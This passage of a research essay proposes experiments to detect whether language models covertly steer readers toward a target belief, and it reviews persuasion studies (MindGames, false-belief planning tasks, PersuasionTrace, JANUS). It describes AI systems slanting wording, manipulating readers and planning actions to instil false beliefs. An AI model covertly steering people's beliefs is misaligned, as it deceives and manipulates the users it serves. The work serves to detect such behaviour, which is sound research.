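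Earlier turns of conversation convey a belief more naturally, but they make the prompt longer, and length alone can have an effect. Jain and colleagues also tried unrelated conversations, generated by ChatGPT and containing nothing about the student, and these raised the same measure by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A better comparison than an empty history is therefore one with the same number of turns, with the chatbot's replies written in advance, that differs only in the sentence where the reader mentions the bridge.

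A conversation can also change what the model says about the topic. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that models' stated beliefs shifted after reading, and that some of the shift remained when the topic-relevant information was masked. If a doubting reader's earlier messages make the model more doubtful about the bridge, its essay will become more alarming, which again works against compensation. The experimenter can detect this by asking the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, how likely the bridge is to be safe.

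When the experimenter gives the model only a persona, the model has to infer the reader's belief and may get it wrong. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) tested how well models predict whether people agree with various propositions. On political propositions, models scored 50.1 out of 100 when given no information about the person, 57.5 with demographic information, 56.8 with some of the person's other beliefs, and 58.5 with both. An experimenter who describes a retired engineer and a young parent could easily be wrong to assume the model will infer that one trusts the bridge and the other doesn't.

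Personas also differ in ways the experimenter wants to keep constant. To address this, the experimenter can write many personas and add the same clues to each. In one version the engineer drives twenty minutes out of her way to avoid the bridge, and in another she walks across it every morning. The parent gets the same two versions. Any difference between the essays that remains after averaging over the personas must come from the clue, although the clue may convey fear or habit as well as belief.

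### A proposed design

No published study seems to have combined these pieces to test a language model for compensation. The design below is a proposal and uses 60 percent as the suspected target belief.

Five starting beliefs, equally spaced in log-odds around the target, would be 17, 36, 60, 80 and 92 percent. The table shows how much three of the imaginary writers from the previous section would push a reader at each starting belief.

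| Writer | 17% | 36% | 60% | 80% | 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at 60% | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Closes half the gap | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wants everyone to be at least 60% sure | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The writers in the last two rows have the same fitted slope, −0.5, so the experimenter can tell them apart only by including readers whose starting belief is above the target. With two starting levels above the target, the comparison is still possible if one essay turns out oddly. If the experimenter has no target in mind, a first round over a wider range can suggest one, and a second round can centre on it.

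Each prompt would also state the reader's belief about something unrelated, such as the chance that a new museum will open on time. This statement would use the same wording and the same five percentages as the one about the bridge, and the experimenter would draw the two numbers independently, giving 25 combinations. If the essays on the bridge vary with the museum number, the model may be reacting to high and low numbers, or to how optimistic the reader sounds. Only variation with the bridge number beyond the variation with the museum number would count toward compensation.

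The experimenter then has to check that the model identified the belief. Jain and colleagues asked models to guess each student's political views from the conversations, then asked the students to rate the guesses for accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45 percent of students and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71 percent. The models' explanations of political topics leaned toward a student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only where the guesses were accurate. Without the ratings, an experimenter might have concluded that students' views did not affect the explanations, when often the models had failed to identify those views.

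In the bridge example, the experimenter would ask the model what probability this reader gives to the bridge being safe. The question would go in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking it before the essay might prompt the model to think about the reader's belief when it otherwise wouldn't. The answers can correct the analysis when the model has to infer the belief rather than copy a percentage stated in the prompt. Suppose the model guesses cautiously, so that each estimate of a reader's log-odds is half the true value. If it aimed at 60 percent, plotting its push against readers' true log-odds would give a slope of −0.5, and the push would reach zero for readers at 69 percent. The experimenter would get both the strength of the compensation and the target wrong. Plotting the push against the model's own estimates would recover a slope of −1 and a target of 60 percent.

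Finally, some readers would change their minds during the conversation. After the first essay, a reader who began at 36 percent writes that they now put the chance at 80 percent and asks for another essay on the bridge's safety. A model steering readers toward 60 percent should switch from a push of +1 to a push of −1. Everything else about the reader stays the same, which can't be guaranteed when comparing two different people.

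But merely asking again can change a model's output. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that asking "are you sure?" made models reverse 46 percent of their answers on average. Other readers should therefore ask for a second essay while repeating their original number or giving no number. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* uses a neutral request for a final answer in a similar way. The model might also infer that its first essay changed the reader's mind and that this reader is easily persuaded. To limit that problem, some readers should change their number in the direction the first essay argued, and others in the opposite direction.

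### The MindGames experiments

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) have already run a persuasion game, MindGames, in which readers' starting states vary at random, but the readers choose between options instead of giving probabilities. Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and planning theory of mind is using that understanding to change someone else's mind.

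In each game, a persuader, either a person or a language model, exchanges messages with a reader who has to choose one of three proposals. In one scenario the proposals are AI policies, and each may raise, lower or leave unchanged the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader has a favourite proposal and knows all nine of these facts, while the reader is missing four. The reader may like, dislike or be indifferent to each of the three outcomes. These values and the missing facts vary from game to game.

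Suppose the persuader wants A and the reader starts out preferring C. The persuader can make A the reader's best option just by saying that A speeds up development, which this reader likes, and that C reduces safety. If the persuader also reveals that B increases both speed and trust, the reader switches to B. Moore and colleagues built every game this way, so the persuader wins by revealing two particular facts and loses by revealing everything. A persuader therefore can't rely on one message for all readers.

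They also worked out how often luck would succeed. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals a randomly chosen fact *n* times, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the term in brackets is the chance of then including both necessary ones. Their product is highest, at 7.5 percent, with six disclosures.

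In the first experiment, the reader was a program that always chose the best proposal given the facts it had. It answered questions about its information and values truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. In half of the games, the persuader could see the reader's information and values, and in the other half it had to ask about them. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 percent of games when it could see them, but did not do significantly better than a 10 percent baseline when it couldn't.

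Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the experiment with a later model, o3, and then replaced the program with people. In the second experiment, the readers played a role with assigned values. In the third, they used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table gives the share of games the persuader won and, in brackets, the average number per game of questions about the reader's state and of facts disclosed.

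| Reader | Persuader | Reader's state hidden | Reader's state shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% (4.7 questions, 5.3 facts) | 65% (3.3, 4.0) |
| Program | People | 29% (6.1, 2.5) | 22% (3.4, 2.4) |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% (0.4, 4.4) | 66% (2.2, 3.7) |
| People playing a role | People | 34% (1.6, 1.9) | 35% (1.4, 1.7) |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% (0.6, 5.1) | 94% (1.1, 4.9) |
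| People with their own values | People | 37% (1.3, 2.6) | 54% (1.3, 1.8) |

The 65 percent success rate that o3 had against the program is good evidence that it could tailor what it disclosed when it could see the reader's state, since disclosing facts unselectively almost never wins. When the state was hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and disclosed twice as many facts. The 2025 experiments suggest that the main difficulty was finding out about the reader. When o1-preview had to choose on each turn between asking for information and disclosing it, its success rate with the state hidden rose to 80 percent, though in only 20 games.

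o3 often persuaded human readers even when it knew almost nothing about them. It won 51 percent of the role-playing games while asking about the reader's state less than once every two games, though its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the reader's state was visible. To test whether o3 persuaded people by choosing the right facts, Moore and colleagues calculated how the program would have responded to the same conversations. With the state hidden, o3's messages would have persuaded the program in only 2 percent of the role-playing games.

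That figure probably exaggerates how poorly o3 matched its messages to its readers. When two proposals were equal, the program kept its earlier choice, while a person could give the persuader the benefit of the doubt. Some readers also volunteered what they cared about, so o3 didn't have to ask. But if o3 had used this information to pick the right facts, the conversations should have persuaded the program too. Moore and colleagues think o3 relied on supplying plenty of information and familiar arguments, and sometimes tried to change what readers valued.

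Like the advocate's essays in the previous section, this is persuasion with very little compensation, if any. Measuring compensation directly would require comparing the facts the persuader disclosed with the facts each reader lacked.

o3 tailored its persuasion in the games where it could see the reader's state, but even this falls short of the pattern in the proposed design. Every reader starts out preferring something other than the persuader's favourite, so the persuader never has to move a reader back toward a middle position. The harmful facts make it possible to say too much, but the persuader is always trying to win a choice, not to leave the reader moderately convinced.

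The human experiments also show that a person's starting state is hard to set. Moore and colleagues excluded games in which the reader's first choice didn't fit the assigned or estimated values. That removed 182 of 366 completed games in the role-playing experiment and 224 of 370 in the one with readers' own values. After the exclusions, o3's 94 percent was based on only 18 games. An experimenter who tells the model that a reader is 20 percent sure of the bridge therefore has to measure the reader's belief before handing over the essay.

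The difference between the hidden and visible conditions matters when choosing how to convey starting beliefs to the model. A stated percentage tells the model what the reader believes, while a persona leaves the model to infer it. If essays vary with the percentage but not with the persona, the model may be able to compensate but bad at inferring what the reader believes. Moore and colleagues add that o3's failure with the program could also reflect limited working memory, weak planning over several steps or an unusually uncooperative reader. MindGames also seems to have no published run on a model newer than o3, which dates from April 2025, so the 6 percent may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

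### Creating a belief by acting

Somewhat newer models have taken a related test in which they couldn't use argument to change anyone's beliefs. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models a small simulated world and a list of beliefs that its characters should end up with. The model could direct characters to other rooms, and it could move objects, put them in containers or change their properties. The characters did as directed and believed only what they had observed.

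In one practice task, the goal is to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it is in the filing cabinet. The solution is to put the laptop in the drawer while she watches, send her to another room and then move it to the cabinet. Harder tasks combine several goals or involve beliefs about beliefs, such as making one person wrong about what another person thinks.

Slater and colleagues ran 600 tasks, 440 of which involved a false belief. On those 440, GPT-5 succeeded 80 percent of the time, human participants 55 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 36 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 percent. GPT-5 and the human participants did about equally well when all the beliefs were true. The comparison is a little uneven because the human participants moved characters on a screen while the models worked in text. Slater and colleagues added the visual version after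 people did unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot.

GPT-5's score shows that a model can plan a sequence of actions to produce a specified belief. o3 struggled to do this in MindGames when it had to question the reader first, but the tasks differ too much to show that newer models have overcome this weakness. Slater and colleagues' characters hide nothing and their rules are simple, so the model never has to find out what they think.

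The experiment also varies the target belief, not the starting one. A researcher could adapt it by having Olivia first see the laptop in the drawer, see it in the cabinet or not see it at all, while keeping the target belief the same. A model that compensates would need different actions for each starting point. Because the characters update their beliefs by known rules, any failure to reach the target would come from the model's plan and not from an unpredictable reader. But the beliefs are all-or-nothing, so this version couldn't measure a slope.

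Asking a model what the reader believes is an imperfect check on whether it has registered that belief, because its answer doesn't prove whether it can use the belief. Slater and colleagues turned each task into a matching set of questions about what the characters believed. GPT-5 failed the questions for 102 of the false-belief tasks, yet completed 74 of those tasks by acting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often did the opposite, answering the questions correctly but failing the task in 172 cases.

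In both sets of experiments, the researchers assigned the aim. The persuaders in MindGames knew which proposal they had to promote, and Slater and colleagues' models were given the desired beliefs. These experiments test ability, and Slater and colleagues point out that theirs give no evidence about when a model would be inclined to try to give someone else a false belief. To test for an unprompted aim, the experimenter has to ask for an essay on the bridge without mentioning what the reader should end up believing. A parallel set of prompts that assigns a target of 60 percent would show whether the design can detect compensation when the model has been told to produce it.

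## Measuring the text and the reader's final belief

After the model writes its essays, the experimenter measures how strongly each essay argues that the bridge is safe or unsafe, and what its reader believes afterward. Both measurements are needed because readers can ignore an essay that steers toward the target belief, or move toward that belief without such an essay.

### Programs, models and people as readers

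The easiest reader to control is a program that follows a fixed updating rule. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, take several such rules from economics and psychology. One of them, Grether's α-β model, has a simple form in log-odds:

final log-odds = α × starting log-odds + β × evidence

The evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which the text should multiply the odds under Bayes' theorem. A reader with α and β both equal to 1 follows the theorem exactly. If α is below 1, the reader partly discounts the starting belief, and if β is below 1, the reader gives the text too little weight.

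Another rule mixes the Bayesian answer with a fixed reference belief. Suppose the reference belief is 60 percent and gets half the weight. After reading an essay with no evidence in it, a reader who starts at 20 percent ends at 40 percent, and one who starts at 80 percent ends at 70 percent. These readers approach 60 percent whatever the model writes, so their convergence isn't evidence that the model is steering them. It therefore makes sense to start with readers for whom α and β are 1, then vary both to see how much the results depend on them.

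A rule like this needs the evidence expressed as a number, which an essay doesn't provide. The programmed reader in MindGames avoided the problem by responding only to a list of facts. Responding to ordinary prose requires a language model, which can either read the text for the program or play the reader itself. Cheng and colleagues tried the second approach with evidence from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. They put the updating rule in the prompt and asked the model to judge the defendant's guilt. Large models followed the rules fairly well, but small ones often didn't. Rewarding small models for following the rules reduced the error in their beliefs by 26.5 percent on parameter values outside those used in training.

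More often, researchers tell a model to play a person. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics and then updated their stances. Each simulation used a persona built from one participant's demographic and personality data. Five of the six models showed no systematic bias when the prompt included the participant's real starting stance, but none produced realistic updates when they had to make up that stance. The models also chose neutral positions too often, and changed their stances more often than people did but by smaller amounts. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) notes that simulated populations can vary less than real ones. Too many neutral answers and too little variation would both bring final beliefs closer together, and an experimenter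 could mistake this convergence for an effect of the essays.

The choice of model to play the reader can matter more than the choice of writer, and an easily moved reader can make even a weak writer look persuasive. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), a single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 0.23 points on a seven-point scale of support for a claim, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 and Mistral-7B by 1.48. Llama-3.2-3B, a much weaker writer, still moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B.

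People are the readers who matter most, but testing them is slow and expensive, and an experimenter can't set their starting beliefs as they can a program's. I expect it's best to test with programs first, to find out whether the text compensates, and then with people, to find out whether the compensation affects them. Models playing people could serve as readers between these two stages if they pass a check like the one in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which compares models' judgments with what people reported after reading the same arguments.

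### PersuasionTrace

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a platform that records how a reader's view changes within a conversation and could supply much of the measurement. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. They then talk with a persuader, usually GPT-5 and usually for four turns, and rate the statement again after each of its messages and at the end. Another model scores each of the persuader's messages for its use of reasoning, emotion and the speaker's credibility.

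Ratings taken during the conversation show changes that a before-and-after comparison would miss. Among 84 participants who discussed social media, 44 barely changed their views, while the other 40 shifted a lot early on and then partly reverted. Measuring belief only after the first message would overestimate the second group's final change. But Moore and colleagues warn that asking the same question repeatedly may encourage people to settle on an answer. A compensation experiment could check for this by questioning some readers only at the end. It should also ask readers how likely the claim is, because "70 percent agreement" isn't a probability and can't be converted to log-odds.

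To simulate readers, Moore and colleagues gave a program an explicit set of beliefs. For each of 27 statements, they built a Bayesian network, a diagram of related beliefs with probabilities for how each one affects the others. The belief that short videos reduce attention spans, for example, would make it more likely that social media are making people stupid. When a message arrives, the simulator goes through three steps:

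1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and scores each one for its direction, its relevance to each belief and its rhetorical style.
2. The program updates the network with fixed equations.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

In the second step, the program updates the odds of the belief using the claim's direction *p*, from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour), and its force *f*, which depends on the claim's relevance and on how much this reader responds to its style. The program computes *u* = 2(*p* − 0.5), then multiplies the odds by 1 + *fu* if *u* is positive or divides them by 1 + *f*|*u*| if *u* is negative. For example, a claim with a direction of 0.9 and a force of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.4, which raises a belief from 50 percent to about 58 percent. A claim with a direction of 0.1 and the same force would then bring it back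 to 50 percent.

These equations suit a compensation test well because a claim multiplies the odds of the belief it addresses by the same number, whatever the starting odds. The update itself therefore doesn't pull doubters and believers together. However, the simulator doesn't account for why the persuader chose these claims and left out others.

Moore and colleagues compared this simulator with two simpler ones. The first was a language model told to play the reader, and the second was the same but with a description of the belief network in its prompt. A judge model rated transcripts of each for how human the reader seemed:

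| Reader | Human-likeness (0–100) | Extra movement from bare slogans | Difference between arguing for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.0 | – | – |
| Explicit belief network | 81.3 | −0.069 | 0.077 |
| Language model playing a reader | 64.7 | +0.076 | 0.154 |
| The same, with the network described in its prompt | 64.2 | +0.098 | 0.236 |

The third column compares GPT-5's arguments with a persuader that only repeated that the statement was true, or that it was false. Both plain language models moved further, on a scale from 0 to 1, in response to the repetition than to the arguments. In one case, GPT-5's arguments left a simulated reader's belief at 3 percent, while repetition took it to 92 percent. The last column shows how much more easily each simulator moved in one direction than the other. One simulated reader who started at 1 percent on letting felons vote rose to 93 percent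 when GPT-5 argued for it, but another who started at 99 percent didn't move when GPT-5 argued against it.

That second fault would be especially damaging here because the most informative reader in the bridge example starts with a belief above the target and has to lower it. If the simulated reader can only raise its belief, even a perfectly aimed essay will fail to bring it to the target.

The evidence for the belief network is weaker than the human-likeness scores suggest. Moore and colleagues also tested how well each simulator predicted the final beliefs of particular people who started from similar positions. The average error was almost the same, at 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both language models, and all the data came from one statement. Although the experiment gives good reason to distrust plainly prompted readers, it offers little evidence so far that the network can forecast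 what people will believe.

### The limit for readers who know the writer's policy

A more careful reader than PersuasionTrace's simulator would ask what the writer was trying to do. Little (2023), a review of formal models of persuasion, defines a fully rational target as someone who understands the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. There is a mathematical limit on how any writer can change such a reader's beliefs.

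The standard account is *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty, and will convict at 50 percent or more. The prosecutor can design the investigation but has to report the result honestly. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best design gives a result of "guilty" for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with this result has exactly a 50 percent chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that only 30 percent are guilty.

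The judge's average belief is still 30 percent, because it is 50 percent in 60 cases and zero in the other 40. The average stays the same under every possible investigation, as long as the reader is rational and knows the writer's policy. If the judge expected the report to raise their estimate of the probability of guilt, they should already have raised it.

Now apply this to a writer who wants every reader to be 60 percent sure that the bridge is safe. If readers know the policy, the one who starts at 20 percent can't expect to end at 60 every time, because the average would be 60 and not 20. The writer can do no better than the following:

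| Reader's starting belief | If the bridge is safe | If the bridge is unsafe | How often the reader expects to end at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Always 60% | 60% one time in six, otherwise 0% | One third of the time |
| 80% | 60% three times in eight, otherwise 100% | Always 60% | Half of the time |

So no policy can bring both readers to 60 percent regardless of the truth. The writer could bring them to the same belief by proving whether the bridge is safe, but then the facts would determine that belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the writer and reader start with the same belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) drops this assumption. The limit still applies to each reader here, because it concerns what that reader expects given their own starting belief.

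The table also shows why an experiment should include many claims, some true and some false. If the bridge really is safe, a writer can move the reader from 20 percent to 60 percent every time without breaking the rule. The limit becomes visible only across claims of both kinds. If nearly all readers still end near 60 percent across that mix, they must be unaware of the policy or not fully rational.

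### Trusting and suspicious readers

A trusting reader, by contrast, treats an essay as if the writer had picked the evidence impartially, as the users did in Chandra and colleagues' simulation of sycophancy. A writer can bring such readers to a belief of 60 percent from any starting point if it can find or invent enough evidence.

Suppose instead that readers know the writer will produce whatever essay would take a trusting reader to 60 percent, whether or not the bridge is safe. The essay is then equally likely in either case, so readers learn nothing about the bridge from it, apart from any facts they can check independently. The reader who began at 20 percent stays there, and so does the one who began at 80, even though the writer compensated fully for their starting beliefs. A test that measured only final beliefs would miss this compensation, which is the behaviour the experimenter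 is looking for.

Many readers will partly trust the writer. Suppose the reader who starts out 20 percent sure that the bridge is safe thinks the writer is honest with probability *h* and otherwise always calls the bridge safe. If the writer calls it safe, the reader's odds that it is safe go up by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). If *h* is 50 percent, the reader moves from 20 to 33 percent. Reaching 60 percent takes a factor of 6, so *h* must be five in six.

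*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to make language models more persuasive. The persuader tells the reader how often to expect a lie. For example, it might say that if the car it is selling is bad, it will lie about this 80 percent of the time and admit it the other 20. The reader can then work out how much to trust a favourable description. The persuader chooses the percentages so that accepting the offer is still rational.

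In one set of tests with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the persuader, model readers accepted 73 percent of ordinary appeals, while readers whose prompts explained Bayesian persuasion accepted only 42 percent. But the explanation gave no protection when the persuader disclosed its policy and worked through the calculation, and the two groups accepted 97 and 99 percent. This result agrees with the prosecutor example, in which full knowledge of the policy doesn't prevent persuasion. It also doesn't contradict the limit on average beliefs, because the experiment measured acceptances, not probabilities. Small reader models tended to accept too readily, while large ones rejected the ordinary appeals.

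People's suspicion also depends on what they know. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had played the part of a language model in training had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded by AI agents than a control group. Two groups of human readers could therefore respond differently to the same essays. The experimenter should tell all readers the same thing about who wrote the essay and why, or could test the effect of this information by telling only half of them that the writer may be trying to steer them.

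### Scoring the text

Suspicious readers can hide compensation, so the experimenter needs a measure of the essay that doesn't depend on its reader. The simplest approach is to give the writing model a fixed list of reassuring and alarming facts about the bridge and see how it uses them.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) provides scores for this purpose. Each of its 160 scenarios has three facts that favour a decision and three that count against it. A model writes a neutral summary of the facts, then another as someone whose institution wants a particular decision, such as a university that wants more students to enrol. The scores compare the two summaries on five features: which facts appear, how much space they get, which come first, how many of the numbers are kept and how favourable the wording is.

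The first score is the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable ones. If an essay includes all three reassuring facts about the bridge and two of the three alarming ones, it scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The score for space is the amount of text on favourable facts minus the amount on unfavourable ones, divided by their total. With 240 words on the reassuring facts and 80 on the alarming ones, the score is 160/320, or 0.5.

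In tests of 12 models, the institution's goal barely changed which facts appeared, and models with a goal still included about 99 percent of the facts on both sides. But all 12 described the facts in more favourable language, and 11 moved the favourable facts significantly closer to the beginning. Counting facts alone would therefore have shown no effect. The effect was largest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal ones. A compensation experiment on a single topic could therefore miss behaviour that would be obvious on another.

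These scores rank essays but don't measure how far each one pushes readers in log-odds. An essay that scores 0.5 is more favourable than one that scores 0.25, but it may not move readers twice as far. To convert the scores to log-odds, the experimenter could give a sample of essays to a separate panel of readers and measure how far their beliefs move.

Stated confidence needs its own score. Two essays can list the same facts in the same order, but one may conclude that a bridge is "very probably safe" and the other that it "may well be safe". Raters can estimate what probability each essay's author gives to the bridge being safe. They should rate the strength of the evidence separately, since an essay can sound certain while offering hardly any evidence.

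Raters must not know whom an essay was written for. If they know that the reader was a doubter and that the experiment is about compensation, they may rate the essay as more reassuring than it is. Someone who isn't rating the essays should first remove phrases like "since you are worried about the bridge", and the raters should see the essays in random order. The judge model in *JANUS* was given the institution's goal, which makes sense for scoring language that favours a known goal. In a compensation experiment, the raters shouldn't know the suspected target either.

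Imitation is another source of error. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models take over one side of existing conversations, then compared their replies with the original human replies and with random lines from other conversations. The models copied features of the other speaker's style, including message length, names mentioned and word choice. In 79 percent of comparisons, they reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than people did.

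Suppose a doubter writes about "cracks" and "collapse" and the model repeats these words while arguing that the bridge is safe. A program that counts alarming words would score the essay as alarming, making it look sycophantic even though it compensated for the reader's doubt. Scoring the essay's claims instead of its words avoids most of this problem. The experimenter could also have another model rewrite all the essays in one style, then check that the facts and the stated confidence are unchanged. A comparison like Blevins and colleagues' would also help. If an essay resembles its own reader's message no more than it resembles a random reader's, there is little imitation left to remove.

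Imitation should matter least when readers state their beliefs in sentences that differ only in a percentage. It is more likely to matter when the starting belief comes from a persona or an earlier conversation.

### Swapping the texts

Even a careful score depends on judgments about what counts as strong evidence, so the swapped-text condition tests the essays directly on readers. The experimenter gives the essay written for the reader at 20 percent to the reader at 80 percent, and vice versa.

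The writer who aims at 60 percent gives the doubter an essay that multiplies their odds by 6 and the believer one that multiplies their odds by 0.375. After the swap, the doubter's odds fall from 0.25 to 0.094 (about 9 percent) and the believer's rise from 4 to 24 (96 percent). They end up further apart than they began because each has read an essay meant to correct the opposite error.

The table gives the results for all five imaginary writers.

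| Writer | Final beliefs with own text | Final beliefs with swapped text | Gap in log-odds, own text | Gap in log-odds, swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at 60% | 60%, 60% | 9%, 96% | 0 | 5.55 |
| Closes half the gap | 38%, 71% | 13%, 91% | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| Same text for all | 27%, 86% | 27%, 86% | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Advocate | 60%, 96% | 60%, 96% | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Sycophant | 11%, 89% | 33%, 67% | 4.16 | 1.39 |

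The sycophant's readers end up with closer beliefs after the swap, since each reads a text meant to please the other. The swap makes no difference to the advocate's readers, or to readers who all get the same text.

The swap also separates what the writer does from what the readers do. Let *D* be the gap between two readers' starting log-odds, and let *s* be the change in the essay's evidence for each unit of starting log-odds. For readers who follow the α-β rule:

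gap with own texts = (α + β*s*) × *D*

gap with swapped texts = (α − β*s*) × *D*

The average of the two gaps is α*D*, which depends only on how much of their starting beliefs the readers keep. Half the difference between the gaps is β*sD*, which is zero unless the essays vary with the reader. The swap therefore distinguishes two cases that earlier both gave final beliefs of 38 and 71 percent. Readers who discount half of their starting log-odds and all read the same essay still end at 38 and 71 percent, while Bayesian readers whose writer closes half the gap end at 13 and 91 percent.

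Real readers may give more weight to evidence that suits them. A compensating writer gives readers unwelcome evidence, and the swap replaces it with welcome evidence, so β would be larger after the swap than before. The average of the two gaps would no longer measure α exactly. But readers would still end up closer together after reading their own texts than after reading swapped ones, so the experimenter could still tell compensation from sycophancy.

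The swap works only if readers don't notice it. A believer who reads "you said there was only a 20 percent chance" will know that the essay was written for someone else, so the experimenter has to remove such lines from every essay, including those that go to their intended readers. Swapping is also much easier with single essays than with conversations, because each of the model's replies in a conversation responds to something a particular reader said.

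### Giving everyone the same text

The fixed-text condition gives every reader the same essay to measure what the readers themselves contribute. If readers follow the α-β rule, the gap shrinks to α*D* whatever the essay says.

Comparing the tailored essays with only one fixed essay could confuse compensation with other effects. An essay written with no reader in mind may be blander than the tailored ones, and readers may respond differently to bland and forceful writing. A reader's starting belief can also affect how far a single text moves them. Cheng and You found that model readers with medium or high confidence in a claim generally moved further toward it than those with low confidence.

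A better design would use the tailored essays themselves as the fixed texts. With five starting beliefs, the experimenter gives the essay written for each belief to readers at all five levels, which makes 25 combinations. Five of these pair readers with essays written for them, and the rest are swaps. Comparing all the readers of one essay gives the fixed-text condition. Averaging over readers gives the force of each essay, and plotting that force against the starting belief the essay was written for shows whether the writer compensates. PersuasionTrace paid its text participants $2.50 each. At that rate, 40 people in each combination would cost $2,500 in total. The experimenter should also use several essays for each starting belief, because a single one might be unusually good or bad.

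### Convergence with no text at all

Suppose people rate the bridge's safety, wait a week without reading anything, and rate it again. Suppose also that both sets of ratings average 50 percent, have the same spread, and correlate at 0.8. If the relationship is roughly linear, people who first said 80 percent will say 74 on average the second time (50 + 0.8 × 30), and those who first said 20 percent will say 26. The gap between the two groups narrows from 60 points to 48 even though neither group read a text.

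This is regression to the mean. A person's rating is partly a steady belief and partly noise, such as a passing mood or a slip in using the scale. Among people who say 80, more have noise that pushed the answer up than noise that pushed it down. The noise is different the next time they answer, so their average rating falls. Other people move outward, so the spread of ratings stays the same and overall opinion hasn't become more moderate.

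The pattern looks very much like compensation. When the experimenter plots the change in rating against the first rating, the noise in the first rating raises the starting value and lowers the change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) gives the resulting slope for a rational reader as

slope = −(variance of the noise) / (variance of the steady beliefs + variance of the noise)

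With a retest correlation of 0.8, noise makes up a fifth of the total variance, so the slope is −0.2. The line crosses zero at the average, 50 percent. An experimenter could easily mistake this for the effect of a writer who aims at 50 percent and closes a fifth of the gap.

Noise can affect measurements of models' beliefs too. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) plots the change in a model's belief against its starting belief to test whether it reasons rationally. A rational reasoner's slope should be zero, because it should already have made any change that was predictable. The paper found positive slopes across many models, meaning that the models became more entrenched in their starting beliefs as they reasoned. Noise pushes the slope down, so it can't explain this result and may have hidden some of the entrenchment. In the biochemistry experiments, which corrected for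 noise, the slopes were negative because models overreacted to new data. A model playing a reader may therefore become more entrenched in its starting belief when it reasons alone, but abandon that belief too readily when it gets an essay.

One way to account for regression to the mean is to include an untreated group, who give both ratings but read something irrelevant in between. Their slope shows how much convergence happens without treatment. PersuasionTrace included such a group, who discussed topics like whether dogs are better than cats. This group was especially important because GPT-5 argued for a statement if the participant's first rating was 50 or less and against it otherwise, so any drift toward the middle counted as persuasion. All three groups that discussed the actual statement moved significantly further than the untreated group, so drift probably doesn't explain the whole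 effect. But the untreated group had only nine people, far too few to estimate how much drift to expect at each starting belief.

Measuring the belief more than once before the essay also helps. Averaging two ratings with independent noise raises the reliability from 0.8 to 0.89, and averaging four raises it to 0.94. The experimenter can instead use the first rating to sort people into groups and measure change from the second. People who first said 80 then average 74 on the second rating, before they read anything. The biochemistry paper uses a version of this method, with an earlier reading of the belief in place of the noisy starting value. In a simulation with a perfectly rational reasoner, noise alone produced a slope of −0.035, and the correction brought it to 0.002. The method requires the noise in the two readings to be independent, so asking again five minutes later doesn't work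 if people remember their first answer.

The best remedy is to assign starting beliefs at random. With a program, the experimenter can set them directly. With people, the experimenter could give a random half of them a reassuring report on the bridge and the other half an alarming one before the model writes anything, then compare the two groups' average ratings. Noise averages out within each group, so if the averages are 70 and 30 percent, regression to the mean won't bring them closer together. The effect of the reports may still fade with time, so an untreated group remains useful.

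Randomly assigning readers their own essay or a swapped one offers similar protection. Both groups regress by the same amount on average, so this drift cancels out of the difference between them.

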